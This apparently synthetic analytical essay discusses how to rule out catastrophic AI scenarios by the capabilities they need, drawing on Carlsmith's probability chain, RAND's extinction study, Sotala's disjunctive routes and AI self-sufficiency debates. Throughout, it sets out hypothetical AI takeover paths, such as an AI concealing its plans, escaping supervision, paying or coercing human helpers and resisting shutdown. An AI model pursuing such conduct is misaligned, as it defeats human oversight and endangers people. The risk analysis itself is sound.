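# Pruning catastrophic AI scenarios by the capabilities they require

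## How a catastrophic scenario is broken into requirements

Pruning a catastrophic artificial intelligence (AI) scenario means ruling it out, or giving it less weight, because something it requires is unavailable. Engineers reason this way about ordinary accidents. A fire needs fuel, heat and oxygen, so they don't plan for one in a sealed room full of nitrogen. AI scenarios are harder to prune because the catastrophes have not happened, many of them involve systems more capable than any now in use, and there are many to consider. Ruling one out would free people to work on the others, but if the argument were wrong, a real danger would go unwatched.

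### What a scenario contains

A scenario is a stated sequence of events by which AI leads to a catastrophe, including who acts, by what means and to what end. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an ordered chain from a hazard, the source of the risk, to a harm. The paper recommends that each scenario state its preconditions and the points at which a safeguard might break the chain. Many writers use "threat model" for the same thing, though the paper keeps "threat modeling" mostly for cases with an adversary who intends the harm. A route is one particular means to a scenario's outcome, where others may exist.

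What a scenario requires depends heavily on its outcome. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, defines a catastrophe as harm on the scale of several million deaths, or a severe disruption of the global social and political order. Extinction is the death of every human being. A pandemic that killed fifty million people would be catastrophic by Chin's definition but would leave over 99% of humanity alive. Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems, whether or not anyone has died. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report from the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, defines an "existential catastrophe" as roughly an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Extinction would qualify, and Carlsmith thinks a permanent and unintended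 loss of control very probably would too. These distinctions matter for pruning because an argument can rule out one outcome without ruling out another. Proof that no pathogen could reach every person on Earth would rule out one way of going extinct, but it would not rule out a pandemic that killed fifty million people.

Three scenarios recur in the literature, and they differ a good deal in what they ask for.

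In the biological weapons scenario, a person or group that wants to cause mass death gets advice from an AI system, makes a dangerous pathogen and releases it. The scenario depends heavily on uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than with the means they had before, usually the internet. It also depends on whether advice can replace tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and mostly learned by practice or from experts.

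In the autonomous replication scenario, an AI system gets computers and money, runs copies of itself and keeps them running without human help. Carlsmith imagines a late stage of something like this, in which the system has so many back-up copies that people could destroy them all only by a drastic step such as shutting down the internet.

Takeover by molecular machines starts with an AI system that designs molecule-sized devices and gets someone to make the first ones. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the AI researcher Soares (2021) describes a version in which the machines spread unnoticed into every human bloodstream and then kill everyone at once. Other versions rely on atomically precise manufacturing, a proposed way to build products by placing molecules or atoms at chosen positions.

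In all three, the actor needs more than capability, which is what a person or system is able to do. The actor also needs access to the AI model, the laboratory or the restricted material, and resources such as money, computers, time and helpers. There must also be intent, since somebody, or some AI system with goals of its own, has to pursue the harm. Touzet and colleagues criticize public risk estimates for mostly stopping at capability. They consider capabilities sources of risk rather than risks themselves, so a test score can inform a risk estimate but not replace it. They take a formula from Wisakanto and colleagues that multiplies the chance that a capability exists by the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and then by the chance that harm follows from the misuse.

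Pruning works mainly on capability because a limit on what anyone can do would apply to every actor. Intent, access and resources vary between actors, so one terrorist group's lack of money, for example, is not evidence that another group lacks it.

### The two premises of a pruning argument

A pruning argument has this form: if a scenario needs A, B and C, and B cannot be obtained, then the scenario fails, however easy A and C are. This reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to deny that B is necessary or that it is unobtainable.

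A capability is necessary to a scenario if the scenario fails without it, whatever else the actor can do. People often make this strong claim without noticing, because a written scenario has to specify some means, and the requirements of those means then look like requirements of the outcome. An actor who lacks one capability may be able to substitute another, such as by paying people to do work that the scenario gave to robots.

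Fault trees, an old tool of safety engineering, show the difference. The analyst starts from the unwanted event and works backwards to its causes, joining them with AND where all must occur and with OR where any one is enough. The finished tree gives the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of causes sufficient for the event. If a catastrophe needs either A and B together or A and D together, removing B still leaves the route through A and D, while removing A blocks both routes. So a capability is necessary for the outcome only if it appears in every minimal cut set, which gives a fairly mechanical check on the first premise, provided that the tree is complete.

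Any list of routes to a catastrophe is probably incomplete. The standard way to account for this is a "leak" term, which stands for the causes the analyst failed to think of. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) mention it in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* but set it to zero for simplicity, while acknowledging that they may have missed some paths. That is reasonable when estimating next year's losses from cyber attacks. In a pruning argument, setting the term to zero would assume that there are no unlisted routes, which is the very point a critic would dispute.

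Pruning can only work on scenarios that someone has spelled out. This problem came up in an exchange between Carlsmith and Soares about how an AI system might gain a decisive advantage over everybody else. Carlsmith remarked that molecular machines and biotechnology seemed uniquely frightening, and that such stories became harder to tell without them, especially if the system wasn't also assumed to have unlimited hacking ability. But Carlsmith added that the things nobody can think of right now might be the largest category. That category is hard to deal with, because a scenario in which AI kills everyone "somehow" has no stated parts to dispute and is nearly useless to anyone deciding what to guard against.

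### What "cannot" can mean

The premise that B cannot be obtained is also ambiguous, because people say "cannot" about very different situations. Placing these situations on a scale helps to distinguish them.

The top level contains things that physical law or mathematical proof rules out, such as an engine that gives out more energy than it takes in, or a program that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. An argument at this level is an impossibility argument in the full sense because it applies to any actor, however intelligent.

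Next come things that are infeasible, which known laws allow but which lie beyond any realistic budget of time, energy or material. Trying every possible 256-bit encryption key is the usual example. There are about 10^77 of them. (Even here the necessity premise needs watching. The number of keys protects a message only against someone who has to try them all, and a flaw in the cipher would let an attacker skip the search.)

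A large region of unknown feasibility lies below that, containing capabilities that nobody has either demonstrated or shown to be impossible. Much of the dispute over molecular machines is about capabilities in this region, and each side tends to count the lack of proof in its own favour.

An inability argument holds, usually on the basis of tests, that a given AI system cannot do a certain thing now. Developers use such arguments to decide whether a model is safe to release, and they may be good enough for that purpose. But Murray and colleagues point out that evidence from such tests applies to only one model and soon becomes obsolete as new ones appear.

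The weakest barrier is cost. Carlsmith's first premise requires AI systems that are "possible and financially feasible" to build, and a system can be possible for decades before it is financially feasible. Cost is also the barrier that AI seems most likely to lower. Murray and colleagues describe work on cyber attacks in which Rodriguez and colleagues identify as bottlenecks the steps that take at least a tenth of an attack's total resources, then measure how much AI reduces the cost of those steps.

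Only the top two levels rule out a scenario permanently. If we don't know whether a step is feasible, that is a reason to give the scenario a lower weight, though how much lower is a matter of judgement. If the step is beyond present systems, the scenario is only postponed, perhaps not for long. If the step is merely expensive, the scenario is still possible. The lower levels are still useful, since a regulator deciding about one model this year can act on an argument that the model cannot perform a step. But it is a mistake to treat a "cannot" from the fourth level as though it came from the first when drawing a conclusion.

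Risk modellers also prune in a looser sense, by likelihood. Murray and colleagues start with 560 combinations of attacker, target and type of attack, and narrow them to those likely over the next twelve months, based on what has happened before and what seems plausible. For instance, amateur hackers do not typically attack well-defended military targets. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this method favours historically familiar scenarios, but argue that novel ones probably make up a small part of the risk within a year. That argument is weaker over longer periods, and the scenarios considered here are mostly novel.

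### The arithmetic of chains

Most requirements are neither certain nor impossible, and then the form of reasoning becomes numerical. For a scenario with three necessary steps,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Each factor after the first is the chance of that step given that the earlier steps have happened. A scenario is pruned when one factor is zero, because the product is then zero. Lowering a factor without making it zero only marks the scenario down. For example, cutting one factor from 40% to 10% reduces the total to a quarter of its previous value.

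Carlsmith's report is the best-known use of this arithmetic on AI catastrophe. It concerns AI systems that can do three things: outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research or military strategy; make and carry out plans; and model the world well enough to predict how gaining power would affect their objectives. Carlsmith worries that such systems might seek power in ways nobody intended. The report sets out six premises about what could happen by 2070, each conditional on the ones before it.

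| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given those above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and financially feasible to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
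| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5% and in May 2022 raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the separate premises in the report. These estimates are imprecise. The product ranged from about 1% with optimistic inputs to about 40% with pessimistic ones, and Carlsmith said the central figure varied between 1% and 10% depending on mood. Carlsmith also invites readers to substitute their own probability for the first premise. A reader who now considers that premise certain and keeps the other five figures gets 7.9%.

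So far each factor has been conditional, as the formula requires. The easiest mistake is to multiply the steps' unconditional probabilities instead. An invented scenario with five steps, each with a 45% chance of success, shows how much this can matter. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 0.45^5, or about 1.8%.

Now suppose that the five steps all depend on one ability, such as carrying out long projects without supervision, and that there is a 50% chance AI systems will have it. If they do, each step works 90% of the time; if they don't, no step works. Each step still has a 45% chance of working (0.5 × 0.9), so an analyst who assessed the steps one at a time would not notice that they share a requirement. But the chance that all five work is 0.5 × 0.9^5, or 29.5%, which is sixteen times as high as it would be if the steps were independent.

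The multiplication rule still holds. Once the first step has worked, the ability must exist, so each later step has a 90% chance of working rather than 45%, and 0.45 × 0.9^4 is again 29.5%. If the first step fails in a fair trial, the chance that the ability exists falls from 50% to about 9%, and every other scenario that depends on the same ability should be considered less likely too.

Even if the steps are strongly correlated, a scenario can't be more likely than its least likely necessary step, which has a 45% chance in this example. If a necessary step has a 1% chance, the whole scenario has at most a 1% chance. Strong evidence that one necessary step is unlikely is therefore a better reason to prune a scenario than moderate doubts about many steps, because those doubts may all turn out to be wrong together.

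### Whether long chains understate risk

Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* criticizes forecasts that multiply middling probabilities across a list of stages. Its example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each about 50%, and arrived at 2%. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, compared with 74% on prediction markets. Yudkowsky found three errors in forecasts of this type. People fail to imagine how much they would have changed their minds by the time the early stages had come true. They overlook alternative ways of reaching a stage. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so listing enough stages can make anything look improbable.

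Soares brought the charge against Carlsmith. He and Yudkowsky both belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of extinction from AI. Soares argued that a forecaster who tries to be reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2^n, whatever the subject. Six steps give about 1.5% and three give 12.5%, and Carlsmith's 5% falls suspiciously between them. Soares also argued that if the first stages of a prediction come true, some force is probably driving all of the stages, as in the 29.5% example.

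Carlsmith had anticipated much of this, warning in the report that its figure is a lower bound because catastrophe could come without all six premises being true. An appendix recasts the argument in three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. This is a weak check, because Carlsmith deliberately kept the numbers consistent between the two versions. There is a better reply in the exchange with Soares, where Carlsmith answered that some claims really are conjunctive, such as the prediction that a person will win the lottery and shortly afterwards get struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark. Multiplying is right for such claims. The skill lies in dividing an argument into the parts it actually has, and a common factor that drives several steps should become a premise with its own probability. Carlsmith did accept that damage of a trillion dollars and complete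 disempowerment might be more correlated than the report allowed for.

The fallacy explains little of the disagreement between Carlsmith and Soares, which came almost entirely from what they believed about the individual premises. Asked for rough numbers on the three-premise version, Soares gave 85%, 95% and 95%, or 77% overall. On the six-premise version, the product was 69%. Doubling the number of premises lowered the estimate by eight percentage points, whereas Carlsmith and Soares differed by more than seventy. However, Soares was on guard against the effect, and a less wary forecaster's estimate might fall further.

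People also make the opposite error. A 1974 passage by Daniel Kahneman, reproduced on the website fs.blog, reports that people tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen, because they start from the chance of a single step and adjust too little. Five steps at 90% each have a 59% chance of all happening, which is lower than most people expect. So refusing to break up a scenario doesn't protect against bias. Jeff Kaufman (2016) defended the method along similar lines in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, after Yudkowsky had cited his estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) as an egregious case of the fallacy. Kaufman's probabilities were already conditional, as a footnote said. He added that businesses routinely predict sales by estimating the share of customers who get past each stage, and that this works better than guessing the total. That's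 a fair point, but businesses have records for every stage, while there are no records of AI takeovers. Yudkowsky's evidence is also thin, since he gives only two examples and one of them is disputed.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI built with present methods would kill everyone. The review split the scenario into five stages, explicitly conditioned each on the ones before, and estimated a 2.6% chance of catastrophe. Max Harms of MIRI replied that saying one has conditioned is not the same as having done it, and gave an example in which the same method makes survival look unlikely. Suppose humanity has to survive superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years, and 99% seems a modest estimate of its chance in any one year. Multiplying the yearly chances gives a 63% chance that humanity dies.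 Whichever outcome is split into more required stages looks unlikely, so it is worth breaking down survival in the same way as catastrophe and checking whether the two estimates can be reconciled.

The pathway models of 2025 try to build the remedy into the method. Murray and colleagues give a shared cause, such as an attacker's skill, its own place in the diagram, higher than all the steps that depend on it. They leave out steps the attacker doesn't need and steps whose failure an earlier step already covers, which removes two causes of overlong chains. Their model still misses some dependence. For example, it does not link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although easier attacks ought to attract more people. Chin works without numbers and maps the path from hazard to harm for six kinds of catastrophe, including biological weapons and both sudden and gradual loss of control.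 Such a map cannot produce a spurious 2%, but it also cannot show which step is least likely. Murray and colleagues can sometimes identify that step because they developed their method on cyber attacks, which have incident reports and base rates. They note that loss of control lacks even a baseline without AI.

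## What an AI would need in order to end humanity

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* is the fullest public attempt to list what an AI catastrophe requires. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published it in May 2025 as a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It deals with the most extreme outcome, the death of every human being, and its list has four entries. The list is useful for testing the idea of a necessary capability, because an ability can appear in every route that somebody has studied and still not be necessary to the outcome.

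### The RAND study

Vermeer describes the project in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", since people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered. They tried to disprove this by working out how an AI might exploit nuclear war, pathogens or climate change. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to, and didn't count any catastrophe that left survivors.

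Looking for a counterexample to one's own view is a sound method, but this hypothesis is hard to test. Because of the word "conclusively", a scenario that is merely uncertain cannot refute it. And if three people fail to describe a way for AI to kill everyone, their own limitations may explain the failure as much as the difficulty of the task does.

RAND's report found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" through nuclear war, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). Nine countries own a little over 12,000 warheads, and Vermeer thinks setting off all of them would most likely leave survivors. People live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all, the fires would raise less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland.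 The finding is a claim of infeasibility, because it compares what extinction would require with the weapons that exist. The nuclear powers had several times as many warheads in the 1980s, so the comparison would need to be redone if arsenals grew that large again.

The team was less certain about pathogens. It could not determine whether they were a likely extinction risk, and could not rule it out. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Reducing eight billion people to four thousand would take a death rate of 99.99995%. The hard part of causing extinction would therefore be killing the last survivors, because they would isolate themselves once they saw what was happening and an AI would then have to go after them.

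Climate change was the strongest challenge to the hypothesis. Ordinary warming from carbon dioxide would not end humanity, because people could move towards the poles. But some gases warm the planet far more strongly and persist for centuries, and the report concludes that a large enough release could leave nowhere habitable. It calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but acknowledges that it is unclear what AI would contribute.

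Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon ruled out only extinction by nuclear weapons used alone. They note that a capable adversary might combine several methods, so no single one would have to reach everybody, and that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Vermeer concludes that killing everyone would be very hard for an AI but not impossible.

### The four requirements

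Across the three routes, the team found that an AI would need the aim of causing extinction, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep operating without human support. Vermeer writes that an AI lacking any of these would fail. In fault-tree terms, this puts all four in every minimal cut set, so the claim covers every possible route, although the evidence comes from only three.

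The aim is the only requirement that is an intent rather than a capability. RAND included it because killing the last survivors would take deliberate effort. Forecasters have reasoned similarly. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an explainer, quotes a participant in a forecasting tournament on existential risk who thought the most common argument there against extinction by AI was the difficulty of killing nearly everybody. Large populations live in remote and harsh places, and an AI might not go out of its way to attack them.

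That reasoning works for an AI attacking a world that people still run, but it is weaker for a world that AI systems already run. If those systems kept expanding their industry, the heat and pollution might eventually make the planet unlivable for people without anyone having aimed at it, as farming has for many other species. A co-author of "Gradual Disempowerment", in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, expects that extinction could come quickly, through a rogue AI, or through a more gradual loss of human power. A sudden extinction therefore seems to require an AI that aims at it, though a slow one probably doesn't.

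An AI would need some control over physical systems to kill people, but each of RAND's routes needs different systems, and the AI doesn't have to operate them itself. According to The Sociable's summary, RAND accepts either human assistance or generally capable robots for the pathogen route. The Existential Risk Observatory (2025), in *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction*, read RAND as requiring robots and objected that an AI could steal money online and hire people instead. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* likewise argues that people should worry about AIs without bodies.

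However, using people in place of robots makes the plan harder to hide, because each helper might work out what the job is for and tell someone. An AI with few robots therefore needs to be better at both persuasion and concealment than an AI with many, and testing only one of these abilities can't show whether the AI has enough of both.

RAND puts persuasion and concealment under one heading, but they have different substitutes. An AI could pay or threaten people instead of persuading them, so tests of how much AI systems change people's minds cover only part of the requirement. Concealment matters only while people could still stop the AI if they knew, so an AI that had already taken power would have little to hide. Concealment is essential to RAND's climate route, which would take a long industrial effort while international monitors were watching.

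The requirement that an AI be able to carry on without people comes mostly from the pathogen route, where the people who run the power stations would die early and the AI would have to keep working to reach the survivors. RAND's minimum list for the climate route, as The Sociable gives it, includes the aim of ending humanity, large-scale manufacturing and concealment, but not this ability. That seems right, because the warming would continue even if the AI stopped running. On RAND's evidence, then, an AI indifferent to its own survival would need this ability only on some routes, while an AI that aimed to survive would need it on all of them.

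### Losing control first

The Observatory, a Dutch non-profit group, has a more basic objection. RAND judged each route by how many people it could kill directly, but those who seize power seldom kill everyone they mean to rule. The Observatory gives the example of Rotterdam, where German bombers killed 1,150 people in May 1940, about one in 8,000 of the country's nine million inhabitants, and the Netherlands surrendered. It argues that an AI with that sort of control could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. On this view, the thing to estimate is how hard it would be for an AI to gain control.

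The comparison shows that taking over a country can require very few deaths. (The count leaves out the soldiers who died in the four days of fighting before the bombing, but including them would hardly change this conclusion.) The comparison is much weaker evidence that an AI could do the same. The Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in the country and could bomb the next city, and the dispute is about whether an AI could get anything equivalent. The occupiers also relied on Dutch officials and railway workers to keep the country running, and they lost control of it after five years because other countries went on fighting.

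One reader replied that the Observatory was unfairly changing the criteria, because RAND had deliberately considered only techniques that could cause extinction, and losing control doesn't make nuclear weapons deadlier. The Observatory answered that whoever holds power over a population can do what they like with it, and that an AI in that position wouldn't need to act quickly.

It's fair for RAND to study only a complete wipeout, and Vermeer is open about that limit. But a takeover followed by a slow extinction also ends in extinction, so Vermeer's claim that an AI must have all four things applies to it. After a takeover, an AI could do without concealment and make people build whatever it needed to live without them. The Observatory's reply therefore counts against the list, even within RAND's scope. But it doesn't show how the takeover would happen, and when readers asked for a concrete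 strategy, the answer stayed general.

The study's scope also means that it gives no reason to discount scenarios that end in loss of control or in a hundred million deaths. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists what AI would have to get much better at before people could lose control of it: making long plans on its own, concealing what it does, escaping supervision, gaining access to important real-world systems and withstanding attempts to switch it off. Some of these overlap with RAND's list, but the Axios list leaves out the two things that are hardest to imagine an AI having soon, the aim of extinction and the ability to live without people. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of control.

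### Other routes and lesser AIs

The Observatory also objects that RAND gave no reason to expect an advanced AI to keep to three routes. Kaj Sotala had made a more general version of this objection in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018). Most discussion at the time followed one story, in which a research group builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes from its creators and takes over the world. Sotala agreed with critics that this story depends on a lot of details. He responded by listing the alternatives at each stage, so that a catastrophe requires A or B or C to happen rather than one particular chain of events.

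Sotala thinks an AI's creators might well release it, so it might not need to break out as it does in the usual story. They might release it for profit, because they trust it or believe it deserves freedom, or because they are close to death and have little to lose. Criminals or terrorists might also release one on purpose. Without hacking anything, an AI could even run a company in practice while officially confined, because its advice had never been wrong and nobody wanted to risk their job by ignoring it.

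Sotala breaks up the idea of superintelligence in a similar way. A superintelligent AI is more or less assumed to be able to take over the world, but an AI with only the abilities needed for a takeover could do so too. Sotala calls these abilities "crucial capabilities" and concentrates on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. How capable an AI must be in each area depends on the world's defences. For example, as the world gets better at stopping outbreaks, an AI would need more skill with biological weapons to pose a major risk.

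An AI would need even less capability to cause a catastrophe short of takeover. Sotala defines a "major strategic advantage" as enough power to pose a catastrophic risk, meaning ten million deaths or more, whereas a "decisive" advantage would give an AI complete control of the world. An AI might even act with poor chances of success if it expected a rival AI to move first. Someone who argues that no AI will be superintelligent at everything has therefore ruled out one scenario, but not most of Sotala's.

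Adding steps to a chain makes it less likely to succeed, while adding alternative routes makes it more likely that at least one will. If three independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, there is a 27% chance that at least one does, and ruling out one route only lowers that to 19%. But independence is as doubtful here as it was for chains. If all the routes share a requirement that has a 10% chance of being met, the chance that any of them works can't exceed 10%, however many routes with that requirement are added. Finding a shared requirement like this therefore helps more with pruning than refuting many scenarios one by one.

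It is hard to name a capability that every AI catastrophe would require. For human extinction, a better candidate is the AI's ability to keep itself running without people, at least if it intends to outlast them.

### Living without people

AI systems run on chips in buildings that need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and for now people provide all of these. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, argues that an AI which killed everyone while this was true would destroy the system that sustains it. The engineers who maintain the grid and make the chips would be dead, and much of their tacit knowledge would be lost. Other organisations have struggled to copy that knowledge even while the people who had it were alive. An AI might work it all out by itself, but it couldn't be confident that it had until it had tested the whole supply chain. Killing everyone before then would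 be more likely to destroy the AI than to give it lasting power.

A reader of the AI Impacts post replied that an AI would obviously need people for more than zero days, and that the interesting question is how many. The reader also thought the post made no effort to consider the problem from the perspective of an AI trying to solve it. This complaint is reasonable, because showing that a careless attack would fail rules out only the scenarios in which the AI is careless.

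How long the AI has to last also matters. In RAND's analysis, it must keep working until the last survivors are dead, which might take months or years. AI Impacts considers an AI that wants to exist indefinitely. A system that could keep running on spare parts for only five years might meet RAND's requirement but would not survive indefinitely.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, an AI evaluation organisation, defined the more demanding standard, self-sufficiency, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. With present technology, it would have to maintain power plants, mine very pure quartz, turn the quartz into chips and put up buildings to house them. Over the long run, it would also have to invent replacements for whatever ran out. Cotra says AI systems clearly can't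 do this now. Yamakawa (2024) similarly separates intelligence, which AI might gain much sooner, from the ability to sustain itself in the physical world.

Cotra's definition depends on deployment as well as ability. An AI that could run a power station still depends on people if they run all the power stations. But Cotra expects deployment to catch up with ability within a couple of years, because AI companies and their suppliers would race to automate as soon as they could. Businesses may openly build, for profit, most of what an AI would need to live without people, although RAND's list makes this sound like something a hostile AI has to achieve for itself. In separate work on robotics, RAND warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI.

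An AI would find it much harder to build the same thing secretly. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a forum post, estimates that the robots and factories would have to grow to roughly the size of the world economy, and concedes that hiding them could be difficult. They would become harder to hide as the AI got closer to independence.

### Robots at the end of 2026

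How soon AI could do without people depends largely on robots. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, disagree about what is holding robots back. Factories already make humanoid robots by the thousand, but the robots aren't very useful. Cotra suspects that the main problem is their brains, while Lee puts more emphasis on the limits of their bodies. Human hands are full of touch sensors and can apply just the right force, and with food and rest a human body works for decades, whereas a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs within days.

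The software that controls robots improved quickly during 2026. In July Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, which can control a whole humanoid robot, including its fingers. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* collects the company's figures, which vary widely by task. A robot unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but installed one in only 36%. It succeeded in 44% of attempts to tie a rubbish bag and 32% of attempts at a task with a dustpan.

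Google DeepMind followed this in November with a model that Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced as its most capable yet. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them, with 96% success. On more than 200 laboratory tasks, including serving food with tongs and tying a bow on a gift box, success rates were 30% to 100% higher than the previous baseline. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), points out that the company did not disclose how many attempts the factory robot made or how long the trial lasted.

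A 96% success rate, though impressive in a demonstration, would be a serious problem in a factory with no people. If the figure applies to each part separately, the robot has only a 36% chance of handling 25 parts in a row without a mistake. Such mistakes matter little when people are around, because someone can pick up what the robot drops. Lee expects that in much of the economy, machines will do 95% to 99% of a job, with a person on hand for the rest. An AI on its own would need robots that could recover from their own mistakes, an ability that a success rate doesn't measure.

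If the gains of 2026 came mostly from better software, they support Cotra's view that better software will get more out of existing robot hardware. But they don't address Lee's main concerns, which are cost, durability and ease of repair. A robot whose elbow motor wears out in a week has to go back to the factory no matter how good its software is.

### How long the dependence might last

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years and could exist within five. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years and a 10% to 20% chance of never happening, with a median estimate of fifty years. Lee's caution comes from reporting on machines that worked long before they were common. Six years before the debate, pavement delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere, but they still haven't. Ten years before the debate, Waymo's self-driving cars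 handled 99% of situations correctly, but nobody could predict how long the remaining errors would take to fix. Even after someone builds a robot with all the abilities of a person, Lee would allow another ten to twenty years to produce hundreds of millions of them cheaply.

Others expect it to go much faster once AI is far more capable. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagines superintelligent AI creating a robot economy in months by converting car factories, much as governments converted civilian industry in wartime. He counts from the arrival of superintelligence, while Cotra and Lee count from the present, so his estimate is closer to Cotra's than it looks. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, start from a more modest assumption, that robots can do most manual work. They expect nearly unlimited demand for robots then,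 but production would still be limited by how fast people can build factories and supply components.

The sharpest disagreement between Cotra and Lee is about tacit knowledge. Lee argues that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI systems on that knowledge, since automating the work is profitable, and that future systems may learn well enough to start badly and improve by trial and error.

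The training would cover the chip factories better than the obscure suppliers behind them, where automation pays less. For those, Cotra relies on general-purpose robots and fast learning. But an AI that had already killed its maintenance staff would have to do its learning before the power failed, which is why AI Impacts put so much weight on testing everything beforehand. (Cotra also sees a possible shortcut through microscopic machines that copy themselves, if such things can be built.)

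It might be hard to tell when AI had become self-sufficient. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses "adequacy" for the first point at which machines could keep an industry going without people, however slowly. Nobody would hand an industry over to machines that could barely run it, so adequacy could arrive without anyone noticing. Cotra thinks AI is already close to adequacy in AI research. It would reach adequacy later in AI production, which includes chips and power, mainly as companies installed AI in enough places and built enough robots for it to operate.

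A takeover requires less than this. Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could control the world while people still did essential physical work for them. That scenario depends on how many people the AI would need. If it needed only hundreds or thousands, a small group of willing or coerced helpers would be enough. Lee agrees that an AI could direct workers through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, but thinks it would need tens of millions of workers, because so many jobs have to be done in a particular place, such as a mine in Chile. Lee hopes that people would refuse to live like that, and a refusal by tens of millions of essential workers would be hard for any AI to survive. Cotra also guesses that the number needed today is in the tens of millions, and wants someone to map the whole chain of production and track how that number changes as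 automation spreads.

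## Physical and computational limits

A limit set by physics or mathematics could rule out a scenario permanently, whereas engineering could remove many of the obstacles that keep AI dependent on people, for example by making robots sturdier. A sceptic might cite such permanent limits to argue that no AI could crack strong encryption, foresee how everyone will react, or go on improving itself forever.

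To prune a scenario, an argument from physical or computational limits has to establish three things. The limit must apply to every actor, however intelligent, and not just reflect what people have managed so far. The scenario must require more than the limit allows. And there must be no alternative that would serve just as well, such as a different method or an imperfect result. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys more than forty impossibility results. It defines an impossibility theorem as a demonstration that a problem "cannot be solved as described in the claim". An actor could therefore avoid the limit by changing the problem, perhaps by accepting an answer that is right 99% of the time.

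Another way to test an impossibility argument is to ask whether it would rule out something people already do. No program can shorten every computer file without losing information, because there are 2^n files of n bits but only 2^n − 1 shorter files, so at least two of the originals would have the same compressed version. This theorem doesn't rule out useful compression software, which works because the files people keep are full of patterns, while the theorem covers all possible files.

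### How far computers are from the limits of physics

No signal travels faster than light, so a message that follows the Earth's surface to the opposite side of the planet takes at least 67 milliseconds. An AI spread around the world therefore could not coordinate its parts instantly. The delay would hardly handicap it in a conflict with people, though, because a person takes about 200 milliseconds to react to a flash of light, and governments often take days or weeks to react to events.

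Heat is a more serious constraint. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least

E = k_B T ln 2

of energy as heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, this comes to 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. The bound exists because the basic laws of physics do not destroy information. When a computer erases a bit, the information has to go somewhere, and it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

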